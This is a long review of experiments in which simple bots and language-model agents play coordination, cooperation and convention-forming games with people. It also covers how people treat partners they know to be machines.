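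To compare the bots with central planning, Shirado and Christakis fixed the colours of the three most connected positions in 20 more groups to match a known solution. Ninety per cent of these groups succeeded, with a median time of 133 seconds, a result statistically indistinguishable from that with the best bots. The bots needed only their neighbours' colours, not the map of the whole network that central planning required.

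### What the bots changed among people

The bots affected links that they were not part of. Shirado and Christakis measured how often players switched to a colour that created more conflicts. In groups without bots, people did this at about 4 per cent of opportunities. Noiseless bots in central positions made people less likely to switch this way. There were fewer conflicts overall, but those that no single change could fix lasted longer. Bots with 30 per cent noise broke up stuck conflicts but kept creating new ones, and even people with few links became more erratic.

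With 10 per cent noise, people in central positions experimented more and people at the edges experimented less. Stuck conflicts ended sooner throughout the network, including those between people with no link to a bot. This was a third-order difference, a change in how people dealt with other people.

The noisier the neighbouring bots were, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours in ratings after the game. They liked the noiseless bots best. A neighbour who changes colour for no visible reason is annoying, even when the change lets someone three links away finish the puzzle.

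In a follow-up, 340 more people played on the same 20 networks that had hosted the best bots, with each bot now marked "B". The typical solution time was 153 seconds, compared with 103 when the bots were hidden. The difference was not significant (P = 0.435), and Shirado and Christakis conclude that the benefit persists when people know about the bots. However, 20 groups are too few to rule out that the labels removed a good part of the benefit. According to the supplement, one player concentrated on the human neighbours because the bots seemed competent, while another kept changing colour to make it easier for the bots to resolve their other conflicts.

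Jones and colleagues later used simulations to study why so few bots could matter. The bots in the experiment could pick at random even when they had no conflict, which means that any member of the six-member trap can start an escape. If members act at random only when they are in conflict, only the two in the middle can start one. When each member has a 15 per cent chance of being noisy, which matches three bots among 20, the risk of a permanent trap falls from 24 to about 9 per cent if noisy members can pick at random at any time, but only to about 17 per cent if they do so only when in conflict.

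The same simulations suggest that the best amount of noise depends on the network. When members had 20 neighbours on average, random picks of the first kind mostly did harm, because each one created many conflicts. In networks of 500 members with few links each, no level of such noise worked well, because someone was nearly always making a mistake. The simulations used two-colour problems and included no people, so the numbers do not carry over directly, but they are a reason not to assume that 10 per cent is right elsewhere.

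### Bots that suggest changing partners

Players in the colouring game shared a goal. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, instead studied a social dilemma, with 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16. In each of 30 rounds, a player either paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or paid nothing. Players had to make the same choice for all their neighbours and did not know when the game would end.

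Participants could sometimes change their neighbours. After each round, the software picked about 5 per cent of all pairs of people. One member of each pair saw whether the other had just cooperated, and could then cut the link between them or create one if they had none.

In most groups, every player also had a link to one bot. Some of these bots only played the game, while others gave their human neighbour an extra chance to make or cut a link with another person, which the neighbour could decline. These extra chances raised the share of pairs that could change from 5 to 16 per cent per round. The bots that made suggestions always cooperated themselves. Eight groups played under each condition:

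| Bots' suggestions | Cooperation in first round | In last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Make or cut links at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Make links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cut links to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that always cooperated but made no suggestions did not stop the decline, and neither did bots that played tit-for-tat. When the benefit is only twice the cost, the network model described earlier requires tit-for-tat agents to make up at least a third of each person's neighbours. Here they made up less than a fifth, so their failure contradicts the model less than it seems to.

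A cooperator's earnings show why cutting links worked. If she has five neighbours and three of them cooperate, she pays 25 cents and receives 30. After cutting one defector, she pays 20 and still receives 30, so her profit rises from 5 to 10 cents. The defector she cut loses 10 cents a round. Introducing people to cooperators gave defectors more people to exploit. Cooperators clustered together and came to earn more than defectors only in the groups whose bots suggested cutting links to defectors. Those groups lost links at first, but by the last round they had about as many as the groups without bots.

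The rise from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent probably overstates the bots' effect, because these groups happened to start with the least cooperation. The average start across all the hidden-bot conditions was 68.2 per cent. The comparison with the groups that had no bots is more informative. That gap was 43 percentage points in the last round, and bots that made random suggestions produced 32 of those points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving people more opportunities to leave bad partners, and a smaller part from the bots' choice of whom to leave.

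In eight further groups, the researchers told players which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from the bots. Cooperation still rose in a similar way.

A final eight groups had a single bot with five links and a more flexible rule. If a neighbour had just defected, the bot replaced that link with one to a cooperator. If a neighbour had cooperated, the bot suggested cutting a link to a defector or, if the neighbour had no defecting partners, adding a link to another cooperator. Cooperation was again significantly higher than without bots. By the later rounds, the bot had moved to the edge of the network and more than half of its suggestions were introductions between cooperators, although introductions had failed when bots made them from the start.

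These bots served partly as infrastructure, since they could offer a change of partner in every round, while people had to wait until the software picked them. The bots' most effective action was to make a recommendation about somebody else. The closest everyday equivalent may be a "people you may know" feature, or one that suggests whom to unfollow. Shirado and Christakis describe cutting links as a form of ostracism and warn that bots that produce tightly knit groups could also encourage groupthink.

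### Bots that pass on ideas

Ueshima, Jones and Christakis (2024), in *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups*, gave bots a more modest job. In their experiment, 1,875 people in 125 groups of 15 searched for a hidden noun among 20,000. A guess earned more points the closer its meaning was to the target's, as measured by word2vec, a program that places words with similar uses near each other. If the target was "dog", "cat" would score well. In each of 25 rounds, players made one guess and then saw their neighbours' guesses and scores.

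Two bots, hidden from the players, sometimes joined the network. Each bot picked one of its neighbours' guesses and passed it to the other bot, which showed it to people in another part of the network. One type of bot picked the guess most similar to the rest, another the least similar, and a third chose at random. If a bot's neighbours had guessed "dog", "cat", "rat" and "desk", the first type would pass on "cat" and the second "desk". None of the bots had access to the target.

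Every group played five games: one with each type of bot, one with no bots and one in which people worked alone. For some groups, the researchers added a decoy by raising the scores of words around a false target. Groups made better guesses on average than people working alone, but their best guesses were no better.

None of the three bots had a clear effect overall. The bots that passed on the most similar guess appeared to help in some of the easier searches, those with no decoy or with a tall but narrow one. People in these searches were already guessing in roughly the right area, so a typical guess was useful to spread. The evidence is weak, because the ranges of plausible effects only just excluded zero and the benefit disappeared when the researchers looked at each group's best guess instead of its average. Ueshima and colleagues warn of false discoveries. They also point out that adding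 bots added links, which might explain some of the improvement over groups without bots, though not the differences between types of bot.

The least similar guesses added the most variety but did not help. Noise helped in the colouring game because those groups had settled into a pattern and needed a disturbance. People searching for a word were already trying many different things and needed to concentrate on the promising ones.

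### Limits of small, friendly games

All three experiments used short games and groups of 15 to 20 people. The experiments did not vary the share of bots systematically, so they cannot test the models' prediction that an intermediate share works best. Players also did not have weeks to learn how the bots worked and take advantage of them. For example, a player who knew that a bot always cooperates might stop cooperating with it.

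The researchers also chose the bots' positions in the network. Outside the laboratory, an agent has to get people to connect to it, and the colouring experiment suggests this could be difficult, because the bots that helped most were not the ones people liked best. Players in that game could not cut their links. If they could, as in the 2020 experiment, they might well drop an erratic neighbour before its mistakes did any good.

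Finally, each group had one designer, who wanted the group to succeed. Nobody added rival bots with a different aim, such as spreading a decoy word or keeping a group divided. The 2020 method would be easy to misuse, since a bot that can suggest cutting links to defectors can also suggest cutting links to a competitor's customers or a political opponent. Players in that experiment could also see how the other person had behaved in the last round before accepting a suggestion, a check that many real networks lack.

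### Language models in similar tasks

Since 2025, researchers have put LLM agents into related experiments. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the word search for people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (released in June 2025). Ten players took turns in a chain, and each made ten guesses and passed the best one to the next player. Some chains had only people and some had only AI. In the rest, the researchers assigned each turn at random to a person or the AI. They did not tell the people that AI might be involved.

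Mixed chains scored highest, with an average best guess of 88 points compared with 65 for Gemini-only chains. Chains of people started more slowly but had caught up with the mixed ones by the last two rounds. Gemini almost always searched close to the hint it received, even when the hint was poor. In the Gemini-only chains, 37 per cent of the words were new to that chain, compared with 58 per cent in the mixed ones. People moved away from poor hints, which gave the model better places to search.

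Chains that combined Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 73, so mixing models helped, but much less than adding people did. Li and colleagues also raised the models' temperature, which makes their output more random. The models used slightly more varied words but scored no better. Random wording is evidently a poor substitute for the kind of noise used in the colouring game, where a bot abandoned its usual rule.

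A similar pattern appeared in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025), in which people and AI selected, rewrote and passed on short stories. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the AI groups began with better stories but became repetitive, while mixed groups started lower and gradually improved. This weakness of AI-only groups may not last, and it does not appear in every task. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* compared 4,541 ideas from teams of LLM agents with 341 from human teams on six problems, and found the LLM teams' ideas considerably more creative, mainly because they were more novel.

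*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tested LLM agents in a networked cooperation game after telling them that their neighbours were human. As the title indicates, the agents reproduced human cooperation at the level of the group but not the behaviour of individuals. A replication of the 2020 experiment with LLMs in place of people could therefore get the right average even if the individual agents didn't behave like people.

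In *LoopBench*, Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025) gave LLM agents a colouring problem with no people involved. The agents were arranged in rings of three, five or eleven and had only two colours, so at least one conflict was unavoidable. They all moved at the same time, so if every agent was red and each switched to avoid its neighbours, they all became green, then all red again on the next switch. Agents running small models such as GPT-4.1 Nano stayed in this loop. Those running OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, often escaped after writing themselves notes to wait a turn before switching. In a few short trials, agents running GPT-5.1 agreed to break ties by identity number.

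On a scale where 100 means staying at the best possible arrangement throughout, o3 scored between 58 and 73, depending on the ring. A simple program in which each member had a 30 per cent chance of reconsidering its colour at each step scored between 75 and 83, but o3 was better at keeping a good arrangement once it had found one.

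## Experiments on shared conventions between people and language models

LLM agents can influence what a group calls things, whereas the bots in the laboratory networks never coined a word. Researchers study this influence with games in which players must agree on a name or description without a leader.

### How a group settles on a name, and how a minority changes it

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, had groups of 24 people play the naming game described earlier, using a picture of a face. Players could type any name, and a mismatch cost them money. After each round they saw their partner's choice and switched partners. They didn't know how many others were playing and earned nothing for agreement across the whole group.

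When people were paired at random, the whole group always ended up using one name. It reached 60 per cent of the group by round 12 and everyone by about round 22. A name that happens to be slightly more common produces more matches, and people keep names that match, so it becomes more common still. When people could meet only the same four neighbours, they matched more often early on, but neighbours settled on local names and no name spread to the whole group. On average, a third of the group used the most popular name.

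Most models treat a consensus as permanent, as Baronchelli (2018) notes in *The emergence of consensus*, although real ones can change quickly. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many determined people it takes to change one. They recruited 194 people and let ten groups of 20 to 30 each settle on a name. They then added a committed minority to each group, made up of confederates who used the same alternative name in every round whatever their partners did.

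In the five groups where the minority made up less than 25 per cent, only 6 per cent of the other members used the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up between 25 and 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent did. In one pair of groups, one extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

A short calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose everyone outside the minority in a large group uses whichever name was more common in their last 12 encounters, and tosses a coin if there was a tie. With a minority of 20 per cent, about 1 per cent of the others will by chance have met the new name often enough to use it. These converts make the name slightly more common, but their share levels off below 2 per cent. With a minority of 25 per cent, about 3 per cent convert at first, which leads to 5 per cent, then 7, and so on until everyone has switched. In the model that Centola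 and colleagues fitted to their players, the tipping point for a large group is 24.3 per cent. They warn that 25 per cent is not universal. In their model, for instance, people with shorter memories are easier to convert.

### Conventions among LLM agents alone

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the naming game with only language models. Groups of 24 agents, all running the same model, met in random pairs, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters but was not told about the wider group. With three of the four models, the group agreed on a letter by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

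Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first move. With the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time at first, which is consistent with chance, but 56.3 per cent of the time by its third encounter. This happened because it responded differently to mirror-image histories. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Testing one agent on its first move would therefore have missed the bias.

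This bias also meant that a committed minority had to be larger to overturn a favoured letter than an unfavoured one. The share of the group required ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the unfavoured letter without any committed agents.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. When they described the game to a model, it identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match was to repeat the same choice. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that every model they asked took it for a two-player game. If each agent had kept using its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled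 on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised outcome also cannot explain why committed minorities succeeded. These are good arguments against the claim that the models reproduced a known result. The models may still have learned from their training data to repeat whatever worked, though people presumably also know to do this.

Ashery and colleagues paired agents at random. A later study, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), extends the game to structured networks.

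### Mixed groups describing one shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and agents together in groups of 24. Each group spent 40 rounds describing a single tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. In each round, randomly paired members each wrote one English sentence about the figure, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. The human participants, students and others recruited through Chinese universities, earned more for higher scores. They knew that any partner might be an AI but not how many agents, if any, were in their group. The agents ran Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can process images.

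Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity between all the members' final sentences, where 1 would mean that they were identical:

| Agents | People | Consensus | Compared with people alone | Pairs joining a person and an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.70 | | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | +8.0% | 23% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | −23.1% | 46% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% | 52% |
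| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | +4.3% | 39% |

The proposed explanation is that a few agents adapt to the people and help them agree, a moderate number resist the people's wording, and a large number lead people to adopt the agents' wording. In the three groups with the most agents, people moved significantly further towards the agents' original wording than the agents moved towards theirs. With three agents, the agents moved further than the people, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.135).

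Averaging across pairs may explain some of the pattern. If people and agents each agreed among themselves but wrote differently from each other, consensus would be lowest where mixed pairs are most common. The recovery at 75 per cent agents also consists largely of agents agreeing with each other, because 153 of that group's 276 pairs join two agents and only 15 join two people.

The content of the final descriptions changed more clearly than the level of agreement. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 (pure geometry) to 1 (a vivid likeness to something real), the average score fell from 0.80 to 0.05. Descriptions of the figure doing something disappeared. A language model did the scoring, but two other models gave the same pattern. Chen and colleagues argue that this shift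 is a disadvantage for the group, since a compact likeness is easier to remember and reuse than a list of parts. The six people in the group with 18 agents were also less satisfied with the final description than those in the group with three.

### Why the agents' descriptions spread

The group drifted towards the agents' descriptions without any agent having to argue for them, and two features of the agents seem to have contributed. Their descriptions were similar from the start, because copies of one model tend to describe a picture in similar words, whereas each person began with their own idea. The agents also changed their wording less, and in the first 20 rounds people borrowed much more from their partners than agents did.

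Chen and colleagues measured what the agents contributed by tracing who had used each surviving word, and each surviving type of description, when it first spread. They adjusted the scores for the agents' share of the group, so 50 per cent means the agents contributed in proportion to that share. With eight agents, the score was 61 per cent for words but only about 36 per cent for types of description. With 18 agents, the score for types of description was 100 per cent. It thus took fewer agents to supply vocabulary than to change how the group saw the figure.

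Chen and colleagues then changed the agents' instructions in two more groups of 16 people and eight agents. Agents told to imitate their partners had less influence on the types of description, and consensus did not change significantly. Agents told to keep their own wording had much more influence, but consensus fell by another 9.6 per cent. These persistent agents resemble a committed minority, and they made up a third of the group, well above the tipping point that Centola and colleagues found. One likely reason they did not win over the whole group is that the people had no convention yet to abandon. Another is that people could concede partially, because similar sentences still earned something, whereas two names in the naming game either match or don't.

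In a last group, the eight agents ran a smaller version of the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Consensus was 0.73, compared with 0.53 with the larger model, and the agents had less influence on the types of description. According to Chen and colleagues, this happened because the smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, which left the people free to agree among themselves. A more capable agent can therefore disrupt a group's agreement more, at least when agents make up this share of the group.

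### Pairs who have to understand each other

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs instead of groups. One partner described one of ten tangrams, and the other had to pick it out. Both then learned whether the choice was right and swapped roles. The 50 turns were split into five blocks, and each tangram came up once per block. The study compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents and mixed pairs. It used data from 109 people, who did not know what kind of partner they had.

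Word overlap in the table below is the number of words that two successive descriptions of a figure share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Ice skater leaning left" and "ice skater" have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5.

| Pair | Correct choices, first to last block | Words per description | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
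| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | highest throughout, about twice the people's by the end |
| One of each | 54% to 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The agents became very accurate with each other but hardly shortened their messages. Writing takes people effort, so they have a reason to be brief that a model lacks. People mostly compared a figure to something (68 per cent of descriptions), while pairs of agents rarely did so without also listing shapes (5 per cent). After a successful description, most speakers reused more of its wording the next time, but GPT-5 did not do so when its partner was a person.

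A second experiment tested whether style was the problem. Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Mixed pairs wrote messages as short as those between people and chose correctly somewhat more often than with the standard instructions (P = 0.04). But they still scored well below pairs of people on accuracy and word overlap, even though 59 per cent of the people thought this version of GPT-5 was human.

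Pairs of GPT-5 agents with the same instructions communicated in short messages and achieved high accuracy. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar ways of interpreting a figure, as well as a similar style. A description such as "leaping dancer" only helps if the partner can see a dancer in the same shape. The result for agent pairs is less certain than the others because the researchers had used games between agents to refine the instructions and had not preregistered that comparison.

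Other experiments have given mixed results on whether agents form conventions even with each other. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs chatted freely while one partner described 12 baskets and the other put them in order. Over four rounds, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points a round for two people but fell by 5 for two GPT-5.2 agents. It fell by 15 points a round when an agent described the baskets to a person, and barely changed when a person described them to an agent. Zhao and Conwell's 2025 tangram experiment with five models, as summarised in *TRACE* (2026), also found no human-like conventions forming between agents, while human pairs improved from 78 to 96 per cent over six rounds.

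The set-ups differ in ways that could matter. Zeng and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would answer quickly, and kept each partner in the same role. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5 with a little reasoning, and had the partners alternate roles. Agents may also understand each other without having agreed on anything, since copies of a model would describe a figure in much the same way to anyone. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) concludes that LLM agents can succeed at such games without forming agreements particular to their partner. However, the GPT-5 pairs did learn something from playing, because they chose correctly only 56 per cent of the time at the start.

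### Adding up to a hidden number

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and language models in a coordination game played without words. Each player submitted a number, and the group won when the numbers added up to a hidden target. After each round, players learned only whether the total was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much. Groups of 2 to 17 played ten games of up to 15 rounds. The human results come from a 2011 experiment, and the new groups contained only LLM agents.

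The difficulty is dividing the correction among the players. If three players learn that their total is 30 too high and each subtracts 30, the total falls by 90. Human groups corrected about 77 per cent of the error on average, while LLM groups corrected 139 per cent and often swung above and below the target. Some people made the problem easier by keeping the same number for a whole game. In the largest groups, 19 per cent of human players did this, but no LLM agent did. People improved from game to game, but the models mostly didn't.

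In groups of two or three that learned only "too high" or "too low", models prompted to reason step by step were faster than people. They needed between 6.7 and 8.1 rounds on average, against 9.3 for people, counting unsolved games as 15. When groups learned the size of the error, people were faster, needing 4.3 rounds against 5.0 for the best model. Mixing different models in a group did not help.

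Maini and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to keep its number more often. Groups often solved the most games when their agents kept their numbers some of the time, rather than almost never or almost always. A moderate amount of noise also worked best in the colouring game.

### Which conclusions depend on the set-up

| Experiment | Players | Goal | Models | People and agents together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
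| Ashery and colleagues | 24, up to 200 | Choose the same letter | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No |
| Chen and colleagues | 24 | Write similar sentences | Qwen2.5-VL | Yes |
| Jones and colleagues | 2 | Pick out one figure of ten | GPT-5 | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2 | Put 12 baskets in order | GPT-5.2 | Yes |
| Maini and colleagues | 2 to 17 | Add up to a hidden number | DeepSeek, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash | No |

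People described tangrams by comparing them to other things, while models described their geometry. This difference is the most dependable finding about mixed networks here because it appeared with two unrelated models, in pairs and in large groups. Both experiments used tangrams, though, so the difference might not appear with other material.

The goal of a game probably affects whether geometric descriptions can become a convention. "An asymmetrical shape made of triangles" would score well in Chen and colleagues' game if the partner wrote something similar, but it would not help anyone pick one tangram out of ten. Players in Chen and colleagues' game therefore had little reason to insist on a more informative description. This may partly explain why people gave way to the agents there, while the mixed pairs in Jones and colleagues' experiment kept misunderstanding each other.

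Whether LLM agents changed their responses more or less than people did depended on the task. They changed their wording less than people when describing a tangram, but changed their numbers far more when looking for a hidden total. A picture that stays the same gives a model little reason to change its description, whereas a message that the total is wrong seems to prompt it to change its number.

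The shares of agents at which Chen and colleagues' groups changed can't be assumed to hold for other agents. Replacing one Qwen model with a smaller one changed consensus by 0.19, nearly as much as the full range across the different shares (0.22). In Fu and colleagues' model, cooperation peaked at about the same shares at which consensus was weakest in Chen and colleagues' groups. The two results are compatible because an agent can reward cooperation without sharing anyone else's vocabulary.

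The claim that a few agents help people agree has the weakest support. It rests on a comparison between one group that included three agents and one group of only people. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the reported P value of 0.001 cannot account for ordinary differences between groups. Another group of 24 people without agents might also have reached 0.75. Testing the claim would require several groups at each proportion of agents, starting with several all-human groups.

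## Experiments on how people treat partners labelled as AI

Most people in the colouring, word-search and tangram experiments did not know which of their partners were artificial. When people know, or think they know, which partners are artificial, they may show the machine penalty by cooperating less with those partners, trusting them less or giving them less money.

### Separating the label from the behaviour

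Suppose people cooperate with a human partner in 60 per cent of rounds and with a known bot in 50 per cent. The bot may have played badly, or people may have been less willing to cooperate with a bot however it played. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, separated these possibilities with the design outlined earlier, misinforming about half of their participants. They recruited 698 people for a repeated prisoner's dilemma of at least 50 rounds and divided them into four groups:

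| | Told that the partner was human | Told that the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was human** | 170 people | 180 people |
| **Partner was a bot** | 160 people | 188 people |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the behaviour, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the label.

The bots ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined during the game while the bots kept their partners' cooperation steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less with any partner they believed to be a bot, enough to cancel the bots' advantage. Bots disclosed as bots got less cooperation than humans identified as human, and caught up late in the game only because cooperation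 between humans had fallen so much.

The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second, whatever the partner had done in the first. In the statistical model for the second round, believing that the partner was human had about half as much weight as the partner's cooperation in the first round.

These early rounds best separate the effect of the label from the effect of the bot's behaviour, because S++ responds to how people treat it. Its target starts at three points a round, the payoff of mutual cooperation, and falls when it earns less. As the target falls, S++ becomes less likely to try to establish cooperation. People defected more against disclosed bots, which lowered those bots' targets further, so part of the later gap may come from the bots' own play. A machine penalty can apparently sustain itself in this way even if people's initial prejudice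 is small.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call the result a trade-off between transparency and efficiency. As a compromise, they told 190 more people that their partner was a bot but that people seemed to do better when they treated it as a human, and this advice had almost no effect.

People might accept some deception in return for better results, much as orchestras have musicians audition behind a screen. But a bot cannot ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to consent to a general policy beforehand. Such a policy is not an option where the law requires disclosure.

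Researchers have since tested how people treat language models under different labels. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds each against partners labelled as humans, rule-based programs and language models. GPT-4 Turbo made every partner's choices. The label affected most measures of cooperation, but the sample was small and the model dates from April 2024.

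### Expecting selfishness or exploiting kindness

People may defect against a machine because they expect it to be selfish and want to protect themselves, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of that. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations against each other in nine experiments, most of them one-shot games in which reputation could not matter.

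The most informative was the trust game. One player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to a second player, who chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. The second player already knows that her partner has cooperated and has nothing to fear. If people defected against machines out of fear, the penalty should appear among first players. It appeared only among second players:

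| Choice | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, final choice | 43% | 22% |

People's predictions are also evidence against the fear explanation. In the trust game, 79 per cent of second players had expected a human partner to cooperate, and 83 per cent had expected an AI partner to cooperate. Predictions for humans and AIs did not differ significantly in any of the one-shot games where Karpus and colleagues asked for them.

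People cooperated less with AI partners than with human ones in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator earns more points. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of it but gets 50 points instead of 100. Most people cooperated in that game, and the small difference between human and AI partners was not significant. This suggests that people did not defect against the AI simply because they like beating machines.

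Karpus and colleagues designed the reciprocity game to make the partner's kindness unmistakable. The partner takes a risk that cannot raise its own earnings, and the participant then decides whether to keep four stars, worth 50 cents each, or split them equally. People who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI. This fits the one-sided sense of obligation that Yasseri and colleagues describe.

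The evidence is much stronger for the trust game than for the others. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and the gaps in chicken and the prisoner's dilemma would narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold in two-sided tests. When they repeated two of the games with different descriptions of the AI, exploitation persisted in the trust game but was weaker in chicken.

### Whether machines can be wronged

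One possible reason people feel so little guilt about exploiting machines is that they deny machines moral standing, meaning that they don't think a machine can be wronged. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may also see a cooperative machine as just following its program, and so not as making a sacrifice that they should return.

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,198 people, who were considerably more generous and reciprocal towards machines when they knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings. This is consistent with the idea that people exploit machines because nobody gets hurt. The paper also reviews the instructions in more than 160 earlier studies and finds drastic differences in what researchers had told participants about the machine's earnings. These differences may explain some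 of the disagreement between experiments on the machine penalty.

People may still exploit an AI when the beneficiary of its earnings is less clearly defined. In some of Karpus and colleagues' repeated experiments, the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the trust game.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* gives further, indirect evidence by comparing 600 people in Japan with the American participants above in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, 56 per cent of second players in Japan cooperated with an AI and 66 per cent with a human, compared with 34 and 75 per cent in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, people in Japan cooperated with both at nearly the same rate (42 and 41 per cent).

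People in Japan who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese participants felt about as bad about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a human. Earlier research had found people in Japan more likely than Americans to think that robots can have feelings and to accept them as objects of moral judgement. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* speculates that these views may explain the guilt, but the study did not measure whether participants thought the AI could be wronged. Concern for reputation could also explain it.

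The paper's claim that exploitation is absent in Japan goes further than its data allow. Across the two games, 61 per cent of the relevant participants in Japan cooperated with an AI and 69 per cent with a human, and the experiment had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. There is stronger evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mostly from the trust game.

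### What other people think of kindness to machines

People may also treat a machine badly because being kind to it does little for their reputation. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) studied this with a game in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*. A Helper decided whether to split her money with a Beneficiary who had none. A Punisher could give up a quarter of his own money to take away half the money of a Helper who refused to share. A Trustor then saw what one of these players had done and decided how much money to send that player. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the recipient chose how much to return.

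Bots could fill any role except Trustor. Replacing a human Beneficiary with a bot changed nearly everything that followed:

| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a refusal to share | 48% | 27% |
| Extra trust a Helper gained by sharing | 54 points | 36 points |
| Extra trust a Punisher gained by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

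Extra trust is the difference between the percentage of their money that Trustors sent to Helpers who had shared and the percentage they sent to Helpers who had refused. When the Beneficiary was human, Trustors sent 68 per cent to Helpers who had shared and 14 per cent to those who had refused, a difference of 54 points. When the Beneficiary was a bot, they sent 63 and 27 per cent, a difference of 36 points. Sharing with a bot earned nearly as much trust as sharing with a person, but refusing a bot reduced trust much less. A person who feels some obligation to a bot therefore still has less reason to act on it, because others are more forgiving if she doesn't.

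Bots lost less when they acted than when they needed help. Bots that punished gained about as much trust as people who punished, while bots that shared gained 45 points, compared with 54 for people who shared.

Makovi and colleagues suspected that people were unsure what others considered right. In a further experiment, Trustors who believed that most people endorsed sharing rewarded sharing with more trust. The researchers then told some Trustors that an overwhelming majority thought Helpers should share. In one experiment, this message raised the extra trust for bots that shared from 44 to 55 points but had no clear effect for people who shared with bots. In another, it raised the extra trust for people who shared with bots from 37 to 46 points, but not for bots that shared. Telling people about a shared norm may increase trust in those who follow it, but the effect is not yet predictable.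 Both analyses also left out Trustors who didn't believe the message, which makes the comparisons less reliable.

### Bargaining in groups of three

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied bargaining in which people could leave a partner out altogether. They analysed the play of 2,234 people recruited in the United States, in 776 groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group divided 12 points by moving around a triangular grid whose cells each represented a possible split. A deal became final when at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, so two could share everything and leave the third with nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of each round, and its value fell steadily to nothing over two minutes. Each player was paid their earnings from one round chosen at random.

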